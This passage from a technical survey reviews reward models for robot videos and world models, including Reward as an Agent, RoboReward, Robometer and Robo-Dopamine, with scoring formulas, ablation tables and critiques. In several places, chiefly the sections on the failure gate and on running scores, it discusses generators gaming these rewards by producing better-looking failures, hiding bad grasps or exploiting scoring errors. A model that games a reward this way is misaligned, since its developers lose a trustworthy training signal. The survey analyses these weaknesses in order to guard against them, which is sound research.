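| Physical invalidation | The clip superficially fits the prompt but breaks physical laws | Open a cardboard tissue box | UnifiedReward-Flex, physics: 3 out of 5 |

These are plausible weaknesses, and lost motion has turned up in other training runs. But the examples are weak evidence of reward hacking, since the scores hardly rose in training. Two of the four scores are also middling, and the table shows only one score for each clip. VideoReward gave the clip with the cans 0.35 for text alignment, and UnifiedReward-Flex gave the tissue-box clip 1 out of 5 for its match with the prompt. These low scores reflect a problem with each clip, but other scores could offset them in a sum or average.

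Li and colleagues argue that good visual or physical scores should never compensate for a failed task, and they built their reward model around that rule.

### From observation to final check

Reward as an Agent combines a VLM with two tools and a set of fixed rules. In the training runs the VLM was Doubao 2.1 Pro, from ByteDance. An initial check can give zero to unusable footage. Otherwise the evaluation goes as follows:

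1. Observation. The VLM describes 32 evenly spaced frames without seeing the instruction.
2. Requirements. It reads the instruction and lists the actions, objects, order and outcomes that the task calls for. This list then stays fixed.
3. Joint assessment. It compares the evidence with the list and judges task completion, physical plausibility and visual quality, citing frames for each requirement.
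4. Renewed inspection. It returns to uncertain points using original frames and enlarged regions. If the clip has 81 frames or fewer, it reviews all of them. For longer clips, it adds up to 16 frames near the disputed moments. CoTracker3, a tool that follows points across frames, draws their paths on the images.
5. Surprise feedback. WMReward reports how poorly V-JEPA 2 predicted the clip, and the VLM reconsiders its assessment in that light.
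6. Requirement repair. The VLM checks whether the assessment has skipped a requirement, added one that the instruction doesn't contain, or contradicted itself. It can make up to three rounds of corrections, each backed by images.
7. Final gates. If it's still unclear whether the task failed, the VLM takes one more look. Fixed rules then turn the assessment into a reward, set the reward to zero, or mark the evaluation as invalid.

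The first step omits the instruction because a VLM that has read "lift the cup" may report a lift that never happened. As in RewardVerse, fixing the requirements keeps the standard from changing to suit the clip.

In one demonstration, the instruction is to keep one arm still while the other fully opens a refrigerator drawer and releases the handle. The agent detected that the drawer was opening, but also that the arm meant to stay still had moved and that the gripper still held the handle at the end, so it rated the task partly done. A one-pass scoring model might have given the clip a full score for the open drawer.

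Neither tool contributes directly to the reward, which seems wise. A tracked point moving with the gripper doesn't prove contact, and the seven published demonstrations suggest that surprise can be misleading. Two successful sweeping clips had surprise values of about 0.465, while two clips in which the agent found no grasp had the lowest values, 0.409 and 0.428. Rewarding low surprise would have helped these two failures most. Seven clips with different scenes and lengths can't settle the matter, but the pattern fits the earlier concern that a clip in which little happens is easy to predict.

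### Turning judgments into a reward

The rules convert each judgment into a number:

| Judgment | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Task completion, T | 1 complete, 0.8 mostly complete, 0.45 partial, 0 failed |
| Physical plausibility, P | 1 plausible, 0.75 minor defects, 0.25 major defects |
| Visual quality, V | 1 clear, 0.8 mildly degraded, 0.3 severely degraded |

Before the gates, the reward is

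(0.70T + 0.20P + 0.10V)(0.5 + 0.5P)

The refrigerator clip had T = 0.45, P = 1 and V = 0.8, so its reward was (0.315 + 0.20 + 0.08) × 1 = 0.595. If the clip had minor physical defects, P would be 0.75 and the reward would be 0.545 × 0.875, or about 0.48.

Physical plausibility appears twice, so it affects the score more than its weight of 0.20 alone would. A clear clip that shows a completed task but has major physical defects scores 0.53, less than the 0.615 for a flawless clip of a partly completed task. If the robot handles the wrong object, T can't exceed 0.2, but an otherwise flawless clip could still score 0.44 unless the final check counts the mistake as a failure.

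Without the failure gate, a flawless-looking clip of a failed task would score 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. The gate sets this to 0. This matters because GRPO divides by the group's spread, which can magnify small differences in score. Suppose the task fails in all eight clips of a group. Without the gate, four flawless-looking clips score 0.30, and four with major physical defects and slight blur score 0.08. Their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the first four had succeeded and the others had failed, so the generator would learn to make better-looking failures. With the gate, all eight score 0, every advantage is 0, and the generator learns nothing from the group.

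A second gate gives zero when the clip doesn't show enough to justify any credit. In another demonstration, a robot is supposed to lower a can into a basket with one arm and then grasp the handle with the other. The agent classified the clip as a failure with low confidence, so the clip received 0 under the uncertainty rule. That zero has the same effect in training as a confirmed failure, so the rule doesn't let the agent abstain.

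Giving unclear clips zero stops a generator from earning partial credit by hiding a bad grasp behind the robot's arm. But a good grasp that the arm happens to hide also gets zero, so training may favour clips that are easy to verify over clips that look like what a robot's camera would record.

The agent abstains only when a tool fails or the report leaves a requirement unresolved. Under the rules, the result is then invalid, and the trainer must repeat the evaluation or leave the clip out. The result was invalid in one of the seven demonstrations, where the agent saw no grasp but could not tell whether the other arm had stayed still.

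### The test on 180 clips

Li and colleagues tested the agent on 100 ordinary clips and 80 challenge clips, which they made by editing videos. One edit repeats the first frame throughout. Another shrinks every frame from the fourteenth on to 6 × 4 pixels and then enlarges it again, which hides the outcome. Others freeze the region around the gripper or cut out a stretch of the action. Automatic labelling classed 57 of the 80 challenge clips as failures, 3 as impossible to judge, and 20 as showing some or full progress.

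The researchers used Doubao 2.1 Pro to classify each reward as reasonable or not, given its explanation. They also counted positive rewards on the 60 clips that should get zero, and zero rewards on the 20 clips that showed progress. They ran every test with two backbones, Doubao 2.1 Pro and the weaker Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, adding one component at a time.

| Configuration | Reasonable, Doubao | Reasonable, Qwen | Positive on 60 negative clips, Doubao / Qwen | Zero on 20 progress clips, Doubao / Qwen |
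|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring by the VLM | 73.3% | 63.9% | 50 / 57 | 1 / 0 |
| + structured report and fixed values | 77.8% | 77.8% | 47 / 52 | 1 / 3 |
| + list of requirements | 86.7% | 76.7% | 53 / 52 | 1 / 4 |
| + observation without the instruction | 94.4% | 80.6% | 42 / 55 | 2 / 5 |
| + renewed inspection | 93.9% | 81.1% | 35 / 42 | 1 / 2 |
| + motion tracking | 94.4% | 82.2% | 37 / 47 | 3 / 3 |
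| + surprise feedback | 95.6% | 81.1% | 40 / 52 | 3 / 3 |
| + requirement repair | 96.7% | 84.4% | 48 / 51 | 3 / 1 |
| + failure gate (full agent) | 98.9% | 88.3% | 0 / 3 | 0 / 1 |

Listing the requirements and observing the clip without the instruction produced most of the rise in reasonable judgments with Doubao, but helped Qwen much less. Returning to the frames reduced false positives with both backbones, but later steps reintroduced most of them. Just before the gate, the agent gave positive rewards to 48 of the 60 negative clips, almost as many as direct scoring did.

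### What the gate changed

The fall from 48 to 0 is partly due to how the reward is calculated. The lowest value the formula can produce is 0.05, for a failed task with major physical defects and severely degraded images. Without the gate, a clip that the agent correctly judges a complete failure still gets a positive reward and counts as an error, so the 48 errors include an unknown number of failures that the agent had already recognised. The 12 clips that did get zero presumably fell under the rules for unusable or unclear footage.

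When the gate was added, Doubao's zeros on progress clips also fell from 3 to 0. The gate can only set rewards to zero, so it could not have caused this drop. The final step probably also includes the extra look at ambiguous clips, which would let some of them keep their credit. If so, the improvement comes from the whole final step, not only the gate.

The two measures are also hard to reconcile. Before the gate, Doubao as judge rejected only 6 of the 180 rewards as unreasonable, so it must have accepted at least 42 of the 48 positive rewards on negative clips. Perhaps it considered a reward of 0.1 or 0.3 close enough to zero, since its prompt asks for "broad calibration tolerance". Some of the automatic labels may also be wrong. Either way, the judge can find most rewards reasonable even when the reward for failure is almost never zero.

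The ablations give the other steps some support. With the gate in place, removing any one of them left Doubao with 5 or 6 false positives and 2 to 4 zeros on progress clips, while the full agent had none of either. For Qwen, removing the requirement repair raised the zeros on progress clips from 1 to 5. These differences amount to only a few clips, but they all favour the full agent. The ablations omit the configuration that would separate the effect of the stages from that of the gate. It would have the VLM score a clip directly, ask it once whether the task failed, and set the reward to zero if it answered yes. This would take far less computation than the full agent and might remove most of the same false positives.

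### How far the result carries

Li and colleagues tested the rewards from 16 versions of the agent on these same 180 clips, revising the prompts, tools and rules between versions. The 98.9% is therefore closer to a training score than a test score. They acknowledge this and don't claim that the result shows generalisation to new clips. Even on new clips, zero errors in 60 would be consistent with a true error rate of about 5%.

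Another problem is that Doubao judged the rewards given by an agent that also ran on Doubao. If the model misreads a clip when assigning a reward, it may misread the clip again when judging, and so accept a wrong reward as reasonable. This could partly explain the gap between the two backbones, 98.9% against 88.3%. Qwen's 3 false positives and 1 wrongly withheld reward don't depend on the judge, and they suggest that the agent still works fairly well with a weaker model. However, these counts rely on automatic labels, which nobody has checked against human ones.

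The comparison with ordinary reward models is not very informative. VideoReward and UnifiedReward-Flex gave positive scores to all 60 negative clips, but neither has a rule that returns zero for failure. Zero also has no special meaning on VideoReward's scale, because the model learned from comparisons. The judge accepted only 19.4% of VideoReward's scores and 23.3% of UnifiedReward-Flex's, but these rates also depend on the range in which each model's scores happen to fall. A fairer test would check whether each reward model scores an edited clip below its unedited original, as IsoVRBench does for other kinds of damage.

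The edits are also cruder than the errors a generator is likely to produce. A repeated first frame or a picture reduced to 24 coloured blocks is easy to spot. A generator trained to maximise the reward would more plausibly leave a gap of a few pixels between gripper and object. In one WorldPhy example, a spoon follows a gripper although one jaw never reaches it, and GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash all accepted the contact as plausible. If an agent's VLM makes that mistake when it inspects the clip again, the gate will miss the error too, because it can act only on failures the agent has recognised.

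### Training three world models

Li and colleagues used the agent to train three world models and tested them on the 174 robotics tasks in PAI-Bench. The benchmark's Domain score is the share of 913 questions about the generated clips that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next answered correctly from eight frames per clip.

| World model | Before training | After training | Gain in points | Gain in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
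| Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B | 83.61 | 84.41 | 0.80 | 7 |
| Kairos3.0-Robot | 83.87 | 86.95 | 3.08 | 28 |
| Kairos3.1 | 85.43 | 88.31 | 2.88 | 26 |

The gain for Cosmos is small enough to be noise. The other two gains are more convincing, and the training tasks did not overlap with the test tasks. But part of Kairos3.0's gain appeared only when the trained model generated video at a higher resolution than it was trained at. At the training resolution, it scored 85.6. If the untrained model's score of 83.87 was measured at a lower resolution, training accounts for less than the full 3.08-point gain.

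The researchers changed the sampling method as well as the reward. GRPO needs varied clips for each prompt, and their new method, DynDiff-GRPO, produces them by adding more randomness to the moving parts of the frame, such as the robot's arm, than to the background. With the agent as the reward in both cases, Kairos3.0 scored 85.63 with DynDiff-GRPO and 84.03 with an existing method, CPS. The CPS score is only 0.16 points above the untrained model's. The comparison is rough because the resolutions may again differ, but it suggests that the sampling method contributed more to the improvement than the reward did.

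The number of VLM calls makes the question more pressing. Each training iteration generates 256 clips, 16 for each of 16 prompts. If each clip needs five or six calls, a cautious reading of the procedure, one update takes more than 1,000. Li and colleagues have not measured this overhead.

No training run varies the reward while keeping the sampling method and everything else fixed. The most useful such experiment would compare training on the full agent's reward with training on direct scores from the same VLM, with and without a failure gate, and have people judge the resulting clips. Those clips would also test the agent under policy-induced shift.

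## RoboReward and Robometer: scoring whole robot trajectories

A reward model for recordings of real robots doesn't need to score realism, only how well the robot did the task. RoboReward gives a finished attempt one grade from 1 to 5, while Robometer estimates progress at every frame. Both are VLMs that process a trajectory's frames in one pass. Both projects faced a shortage of recorded failures, because most robot recordings show successes.

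### Success as a question about a video

Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) presented an early version of the idea in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*. They turned success detection into a question about a video, such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?", and called this format SuccessVQA. They trained Flamingo, a three-billion-parameter VLM, to answer yes or no for clips of eight frames taken one second apart, then compared it with success detectors that other researchers had built specifically for each setting.

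On a real robot arm that inserted and removed gears, the researchers switched to a camera at the back of the basket that held the gears. Flamingo's accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points, depending on the task. The specialised detectors' accuracy fell by 12 to 48 points, to near chance on three of the six tasks. Adding unrelated objects to the basket lowered Flamingo's accuracy by at most 4.5 points and the specialised detectors' by up to 27. The accuracies before these changes were measured partly on training episodes, so some of the losses may come from testing on new episodes.

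Accuracy fell on new tasks. In a simulated household, Flamingo's accuracy was 83.4% on familiar tasks and 59.3% on unseen ones, where chance is 50%. The specialised detector fell to 49.9% on the unseen tasks. The training tasks included arranging objects in an arc or a triangle, and a test task was to arrange them in a square. On first-person videos of people doing everyday jobs, Flamingo was right on 99% of training clips but only 62% of new ones.

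### One grade for the whole attempt

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with five grades:

| Grade | What the final state shows |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change towards the goal |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but one major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | The right result except for one minor requirement |
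| 5 | Every requirement met |

RoboReward grades progress on a five-level scale, a choice based on an experiment in a robot simulator. Policies learned faster from a reward model that predicted progress than from one that predicted only success, and five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale. The grade depends only on the final state, so a robot that places a plate correctly could get a 5 even if it handled the plate dangerously on the way.

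The recordings come from Open X-Embodiment (OXE) and RoboArena. OXE combines about a million demonstrations from many laboratories. Lee and colleagues took up to 1,200 episodes from each of its datasets and graded them all 5 because they show successes. RoboArena contains attempts by robot policies under evaluation, including natural failures. Human evaluators scored these attempts from 0 to 100, and Lee and colleagues converted the scores to the five grades.

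RoboReward made negative examples from the successful recordings in two ways. One is clipping, which cuts a recording short but keeps its instruction. If the task is to put a pepper in a pot, a clip that stops when the gripper closes on the pepper might get a score of 2.

Relabelling keeps the whole video and changes the instruction. GPT-5 mini, a general VLM, describes the video and plans instructions that the video would satisfy to different degrees. A small language model writes the instructions, and GPT-5 mini rejects those that don't fit their intended grades. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove, the instruction "clean the pot on the stove" would earn a grade of 1. An instruction to put the pepper on a shelf would earn partial credit, because the robot did move the pepper.

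A clipped video shows the robot doing everything right until the recording stops, and a relabelled one shows it doing a different task competently, so neither contains a botched attempt. Such failures, like a pepper landing beside the pot, could appear only in the RoboArena recordings, which make up 16% of the 45,072 training examples. Lee and colleagues used these examples to train two versions of RoboReward, with four and eight billion parameters, from Qwen3-VL.

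### Errors by robot and scene

Their test set, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 examples from the same two sources, and a person checked each one. Its task descriptions don't appear in the training data, but all 23 of its subsets also supplied training examples, so it mainly tests new tasks on familiar robots, often in familiar scenes. The table gives the average difference between the predicted and correct grades for some of the subsets.

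| Subset | Robot | Training examples | RoboReward-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD Pick Place | xArm | 2,384 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Freiburg Franka Play | Franka | 2,856 | 0.47 | 1.39 | 1.08 |
| LSMO | Cobotta | 97 | 0.49 | 1.42 | 0.68 |
| RoboArena | Franka | 7,337 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| UCSD Kitchen | xArm | 393 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Austin VIOLA | Franka | 167 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
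| UTokyo Bimanual | Two xArms | 161 | 1.39 | 1.09 | 1.59 |
| Average of all 23 | – | 45,072 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

Training reduced the error on 19 subsets, left it unchanged on one and increased it on three: UCSD Kitchen, Austin VIOLA and UTokyo Bimanual. A shortage of training examples may explain the last two, though LSMO had even fewer and improved a great deal. The type of robot arm doesn't explain the pattern, since xArms appear in both the best and the worst results. RoboReward's error may be several times as high on one subset as on another, so a developer with a new laboratory setup can't rely on the average error.

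RoboReward-8B has the lowest average error of the 22 models tested, but GPT-5 mini is close behind and is the more accurate of the two on 12 of the 23 subsets. The test probably favours GPT-5 mini, which helped write the synthetic examples and rejected those whose grades it judged wrong. That could also explain why it beat the larger GPT-5, whose average error was 0.81. The general VLMs tested here all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

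### How much the synthetic negatives helped

Lee and colleagues retrained the 4-billion-parameter model without some of the negative examples. The first row below shows results for the same VLM before any of this training.

| Training data | Error, average of all subsets | Error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| RoboArena and successful OXE recordings | 1.45 | 0.80 |
| The same, plus relabelled instructions | 1.08 | 0.81 |
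| The same, plus relabelled instructions and clips | 0.85 | 0.81 |

RoboReward concludes that a general-purpose reward model needs synthetic negatives, but the results support a narrower claim. For the model in the second row, every OXE recording in the training data had a grade of 5, so the model could have learned that anything unlike a RoboArena video is a success. This would explain why it did worse than the untrained VLM. Adding synthetic negatives corrects that, but the failures in the OXE part of the test are also synthetic, made by clipping and relabelling videos.

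The synthetic negatives made no measurable difference on RoboArena, where the failures are natural. They might still help with natural failures on robots that have no failure recordings. Training without any RoboArena data and then testing on RoboArena would show whether they do. The section on RoboArena and RRM-Bench-1K covers how both RoboReward and Robometer handle natural failures.

Relabelling may also allow a shortcut. People wrote the original instructions and a language model wrote the replacements, so a reward model may be able to infer a grade below 5 from the wording alone. The researchers reduced this risk by having the same language model correct the spelling and grammar of the original instructions. Clipping reduces it further, because clips keep the original instruction but get lower grades. Measuring how well a model can predict the grades from the instructions alone would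 show how much of the shortcut remains.

### Training real robots with RoboReward

The researchers then trained a WidowX arm on two tasks in scenes that were not in RoboReward's training data, although 3,826 of its training examples include WidowX arms. The learning algorithm, DSRL, keeps an existing policy's weights fixed and learns which random noise to feed the policy. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

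| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward was clearly more useful than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general VLM that Google trained further on robotics data. In one attempt, the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the Gemini model gave it a 5. Its description of the video also had the gripper closing on the handle and pulling. It gave only a 2 to a different attempt that did open the drawer. The person's advantage over RoboReward is less certain, because it was only five trials out of 20 on the first task and two on the second.

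Lee and colleagues argue that lower error on a fixed test set leads to better policies. In simulation, they found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policies trained with it, much stronger than the weak correlation found for language models. However, the reward models were all the same network at different stages of training, including before any training, and some were presumably very poor. The result is good evidence that very inaccurate reward models produce worse policies, but it may not help a developer choose between two good reward models.

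### Robometer's three outputs

RoboReward's final grade doesn't indicate when an attempt went wrong. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model that scores every frame and can also learn from ungraded failures. It starts from the same VLM as RoboReward-4B.

During training, Robometer reads two trajectories, each reduced to eight frames so that it can't judge them by their length. The input has a marker after every frame of the first trajectory and one more after both trajectories. As in VideoReward, a marker reflects only what comes before it, which is the attempt so far for a frame's marker and both attempts for the last one. Small networks turn the markers into three outputs:

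- progress at each frame, as probabilities for ten bins between 0 and 1
- the probability at each frame that the task is complete
- the probability that the first trajectory does the task better than the second

The loss adds one term for each output, with equal weight:

L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ

L_pref = −log q if the first trajectory is better, and −log(1 − q) if the second is

L_prog = −(1/T) Σ_t Σ_i y_{t,i} log p_{t,i}

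L_succ = −(1/T) Σ_t w_t [s_t log c_t + (1 − s_t) log(1 − c_t)]

In the first term, q is the predicted probability that the first trajectory is better. The penalty is the same negative logarithm as in Bradley–Terry training.

In the second, T is the number of frames, p_{t,i} is the predicted probability of bin i at frame t, and y_{t,i} is its target. For successful demonstrations, the target comes from elapsed time, so frame 5 of 8 has a progress of 0.625. If the nearest bins are centred on 0.55 and 0.65, their targets are 0.25 and 0.75, which makes the weighted average of the bin centres 0.625. To score a new frame, Robometer averages the bin centres in the same way, using its predicted probabilities as weights.

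In the third, s_t is 1 if the task is complete at frame t and 0 otherwise, and c_t is the predicted probability of completion. The weights w_t keep the many unfinished frames from dominating the few finished ones. The researchers leave out frames close to completion, where the correct label is often unclear.

Robometer compares the two trajectories directly, whereas a Bradley–Terry model scores each one separately. But the scores used to train a policy come from Robometer's progress output for a single trajectory. Training on comparisons therefore helps those scores only indirectly, by changing the features that all three outputs share.

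### Learning from unlabelled failures

If a robot picks up a marker, drops it, picks it up again and runs out of time, elapsed time is a poor measure of its progress, and a person scoring the attempt would have to decide how much each event counts. Comparing it with a successful attempt only requires judging that the successful one is better. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of progress models that a model can usually compare two attempts more reliably than it can give either an absolute score. Comparisons don't provide a scale, so Robometer gets one from the progress labels on successful demonstrations.

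There are three kinds of training pairs. The first kind shows a better and a worse attempt at the same instruction. The second shows two different tasks, with the instruction for only one. The trajectory that doesn't match it loses the comparison, and its progress target is 0 at every frame. The third pairs a successful recording with a version that plays part of it backwards.

The training set, RBM-1M, holds about 1.06 million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people, including RoboReward's 45,072 examples. Different camera views of the same attempt count as separate trajectories. About 140,000 trajectories, or 13%, come from collections that mix successes and failures, and nearly three-quarters of those are simulated, so real-world failures are a small part of the set.

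Liang and colleagues also corrected the progress labels, because people often keep recording after the robot has finished. They watched ten recordings from each dataset, estimated when the task usually ended, and treated later frames as complete. If the end varied too much within a dataset, as in a large collection of household videos, they used its recordings only for comparisons.

### What is new in RBM-EVAL

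The in-distribution part of RBM-EVAL contains new trajectories from datasets that are also in RBM-1M. For the out-of-distribution part, three universities recorded new trajectories with their own scenes and camera positions. Liang and colleagues report two different sizes for this part, 976 and 571 trajectories. Its robots include the Franka and xArm, which appear in RBM-1M, and the Koch, Trossen and SO-101 arms, which don't. Many of the tasks are familiar, such as moving a banana or folding a towel, so this part tests new scenes, cameras and robots more than new tasks.

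The researchers labelled the attempts as failed, suboptimal or successful, and measured how well each reward model's final scores matched that order. Their measure is Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order. Tied scores count as neither right nor wrong. If a model orders 60 of 100 pairs correctly and 10 incorrectly, and gives equal scores in the other 30, its τ is 0.50.

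| Collection | Robot in RBM-1M? | RoboReward-4B | Robometer, RoboReward's data | Robometer, RBM-1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USC Franka | Yes | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| MIT Franka | Yes | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| USC xArm | Yes | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| USC Koch | No | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| USC Trossen | No | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| UTD SO-101 | No | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Average | – | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

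Robometer scores about as well on new robots as on familiar ones, with averages of 0.64 and 0.65. This is good evidence that it can generalise to a new arm, at least for ordinary tabletop tasks. The larger training set seems to have helped mainly with familiar robots, where the average rose from 0.49 to 0.65, compared with a rise from 0.62 to 0.64 on new robots. Some collections contain fewer than 40 trajectories, so differences between individual rows could easily be noise.

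With the same VLM and the same data, Robometer's design improved τ by only 0.05 over RoboReward-4B. Some of that gain may come from ties, since RoboReward has only five grades and must often give two attempts the same one. The design also helped on RoboRewardBench, where a version of Robometer trained on RoboReward's data had an average error of 0.75, compared with 0.85 for RoboReward-4B. The larger RoboReward-8B had a lower error than both, at 0.67.

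Performance may drop further on unfamiliar failures. On RoboFAC, a separate collection of robot failures and corrections, Robometer's τ was 0.44. Fine-tuning Robometer on RoboFAC raised τ to 0.80, while fine-tuning the original VLM in the same way gave only 0.10. A developer who can collect some local failures would probably benefit from fine-tuning Robometer on them rather than the original VLM.

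### What the comparisons add

Liang and colleagues also trained Robometer with and without the comparisons and the failed attempts. The table gives averages over the six out-of-distribution collections. The last column is the average final score of successful attempts minus that of failed ones.

| Training | Value-order correlation | Kendall's τ | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
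| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Training on comparisons helped even before the researchers added real failures, and adding the failures helped further. Value-order correlation (VOC) would not have shown most of the improvement from adding failures, because it is measured only on successful attempts. A model can have a high VOC while giving failed attempts nearly the same final score as successful ones. In LIBERO, a robot simulator, the version trained on progress alone had a VOC of 0.96, but its final scores for successful attempts were only 0.11 higher than for failed ones.

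Adding comparisons and failures raised τ from 0.63 to 0.92 in LIBERO. Part of that gain probably came from testing the model on the same kind of failure it had seen in training. Although the test tasks were new, the training and test failures were both made by adding random noise to a successful robot's actions.

The rewound videos mattered more than the other kinds of pair. Leaving them out lowered τ on the out-of-distribution videos from 0.64 to 0.48, while leaving out pairs of different tasks lowered it to 0.56. This is surprising, because rewound videos don't much resemble real failures. They may help mainly by breaking the link between elapsed time and progress.

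### Reworded instructions

On RoboRMBench, the benchmark of paraphrased instructions, RoboReward-8B was more consistent than the two general VLMs, but some paraphrases still reversed its assessment. Its training data may explain some of those changes. Relabelling gives one video several instructions with different grades, and Lee and colleagues prompted the language model not to write paraphrases, so a new instruction for the same video usually comes with a new grade. Adding paraphrases with unchanged grades would take little work and would train the model to keep its score when only the wording changes.

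The hardest paraphrases switch between describing an action and describing its goal. RoboReward's grades depend only on the final state, so they are not well suited to instructions about the order of two actions. For example, if the robot must wipe a plate before placing it on a rack, the final state may look the same whichever it did first.

Robometer's scores can also depend on how much detail the instruction gives. For a recording of a robot making coffee, progress scores stalled or sometimes fell when the instruction was short. They rose steadily when it spelled out steps such as inserting the pod and closing the lid. Liang and colleagues use this example to show that Robometer can follow a long task if the instruction is detailed enough. But developers usually write short instructions, so they may get misleading scores. Unlike RoboRMBench, this example doesn't test paraphrases, because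 the longer instruction adds information.

### A final grade or a running score

Robometer computes each score in a running series from a single pass over eight frames of the attempt so far, including the first and the current one. Producing 200 scores therefore takes 200 passes, but none of them goes back to inspect a doubtful moment more closely. In a two-minute recording, eight evenly spaced frames are about 17 seconds apart, so a robot could drop a cup and recover it between two of them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer can miss important past events in long tasks, and that a weak grip may not show in the video until the object falls.

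A running score is most useful while the robot is still acting or when good and bad moments occur in the same recording. The researchers tried Robometer in four such uses:

- They used it to improve an existing policy on a Franka arm. Success at moving a bowl from a dish rack to a table rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% using RoboReward-4B. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward-4B brought no improvement.
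- They trained policies for an SO-101 arm from a mixture of good and poor demonstrations. Robometer's scores led to about 2.4 times the success rate of the best alternative.
- They searched unlabelled recordings of a two-armed Trossen robot for useful examples of a task. Policies trained on Robometer's selection succeeded about 4.5 times as often as those trained on the best alternative's.
- They used it to detect failures in 100 attempts by a Franka arm. Its average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward-4B and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini.

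The SO-101 and Trossen experiments are the most relevant to distribution shift, because those robots are not in RBM-1M. Each success rate in the policy experiments comes from 20 trials, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

These experiments don't show how much of Robometer's advantage comes from scoring every frame, because it also had far more training data and a separate output for detecting success. In the online training, the researchers used RoboReward's grades to decide when an attempt was finished, although its developers designed it for complete episodes. It often gave the top grade when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and rewarded the mistake. A single grade at the end would also have been wrong in those cases. Training one policy on Robometer's running score and another on only its final score would isolate the effect of scoring every frame.

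For short tasks, an accurate final judgement may be enough. In the WidowX experiments, the best policies learned from a person's yes-or-no reward at the end of each attempt. A running score should help more in longer tasks, but it also gives a policy more chances to exploit scoring errors. The section on CriticHack covers this problem, with Robometer as the training target.

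## Robo-Dopamine: scoring a robot's progress one change at a time

Robometer estimates progress separately at every frame. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a VLM, called the General Reward Model (GRM), to compare two moments and estimate how much progress the robot made or lost between them. Comparing moments directly should make setbacks easier to detect, but a full progress curve needs a long chain of comparisons, and errors can build up along it.

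### From two moments to a hop

The GRM receives the task description, pictures of the start and the goal, and camera images from a "before" and an "after" moment. It returns a hop between −1 and 1. If progress is p before and q after, the correct hop is

H = (q − p)/(1 − p) for a gain

H = (q − p)/p for a loss

A positive hop is the share of the remaining progress that the robot covered, and a negative hop is the share of its existing progress that it lost. If progress is at 0.4, a hop of +0.5 covers half of the remaining 0.6 and raises it to 0.7. A hop of −0.5 then loses half of that, leaving 0.35. Chaining hops therefore keeps the progress estimate between 0 and 1, whereas adding up predicted differences could push it outside that range.

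The training set has 35 million pairs, from about 3,400 hours of video of real robots, simulated robots and people. Annotators marked where each subtask ends. Every subtask counts for the same amount of progress, and progress within a subtask follows elapsed time. If three subtasks take 10, 10 and 80 seconds, finishing the second brings progress to 0.67, whereas labels based on elapsed time alone would give 0.2.

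Negative hops come from the same successful demonstrations, with the later moment as "before". Like Robometer's rewound videos, they contain no real failures.

### How one wrong hop carries forward

Each hop is applied to the previous estimate, so a wrong hop affects every later estimate. Suppose the −0.5 in the example was a mistake and the robot is still at 0.7, while the estimate is 0.35. If the robot then advances to 0.85, the correct hop is +0.5, but the estimate rises only to 0.675. The error has shrunk from 0.35 to 0.175. Each later correct hop H multiplies the error by 1 − |H|, so the error shrinks as the robot approaches the goal but stays the same while the robot stands still.

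Small errors in the same direction do more damage. If the GRM returns +0.01 in each of 100 comparisons while the robot stands still at the start, estimated progress rises from 0 to 0.63.

To limit this drift, Tan and colleagues average the chained estimate with two others, one from comparing the current moment with the start and one from comparing it with the goal. If only the hop in the example is wrong, the average is (0.35 + 0.7 + 0.7)/3 = 0.58, and it recovers to 0.66 at the next step even if the robot doesn't move. But the same network makes all three comparisons, so an unfamiliar scene could make them all wrong at once.

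For unfamiliar states, the researchers add an optional check. Let F be the estimate from the start, B the estimate from the goal, and m their mean. The check computes a weight

w = exp(−α(|B − F|/m)²)

and updates progress by

new progress = old progress + (w/2)(m − old progress + Δ)

where Δ is the change implied by the latest hop. If F and B agree, w is 1 and the new value is the average of m and the chained estimate. If they disagree strongly, w is near 0 and the score stays where it was.

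In simulation, α was 20, which makes w 0.78 when F = 0.85 and B = 0.95, but about 0.0001 when F = 0.1 and B = 0.2. The same gap of 0.1 therefore almost stops the score from changing early in a task, so the check may withhold a lot of early progress. It can also keep the score from falling when the robot loses progress, if the failure looks unfamiliar. Tan and colleagues report that F and B diverge on unfamiliar states, but they give no figures for this and no ablation of the check.

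### Several cameras

The GRM can use a front camera and a camera on each wrist. When the robot's hand blocks the front camera's view of an object, a wrist camera may still show whether the gripper holds it. Some views are randomly dropped during training so that the model also works with fewer views.

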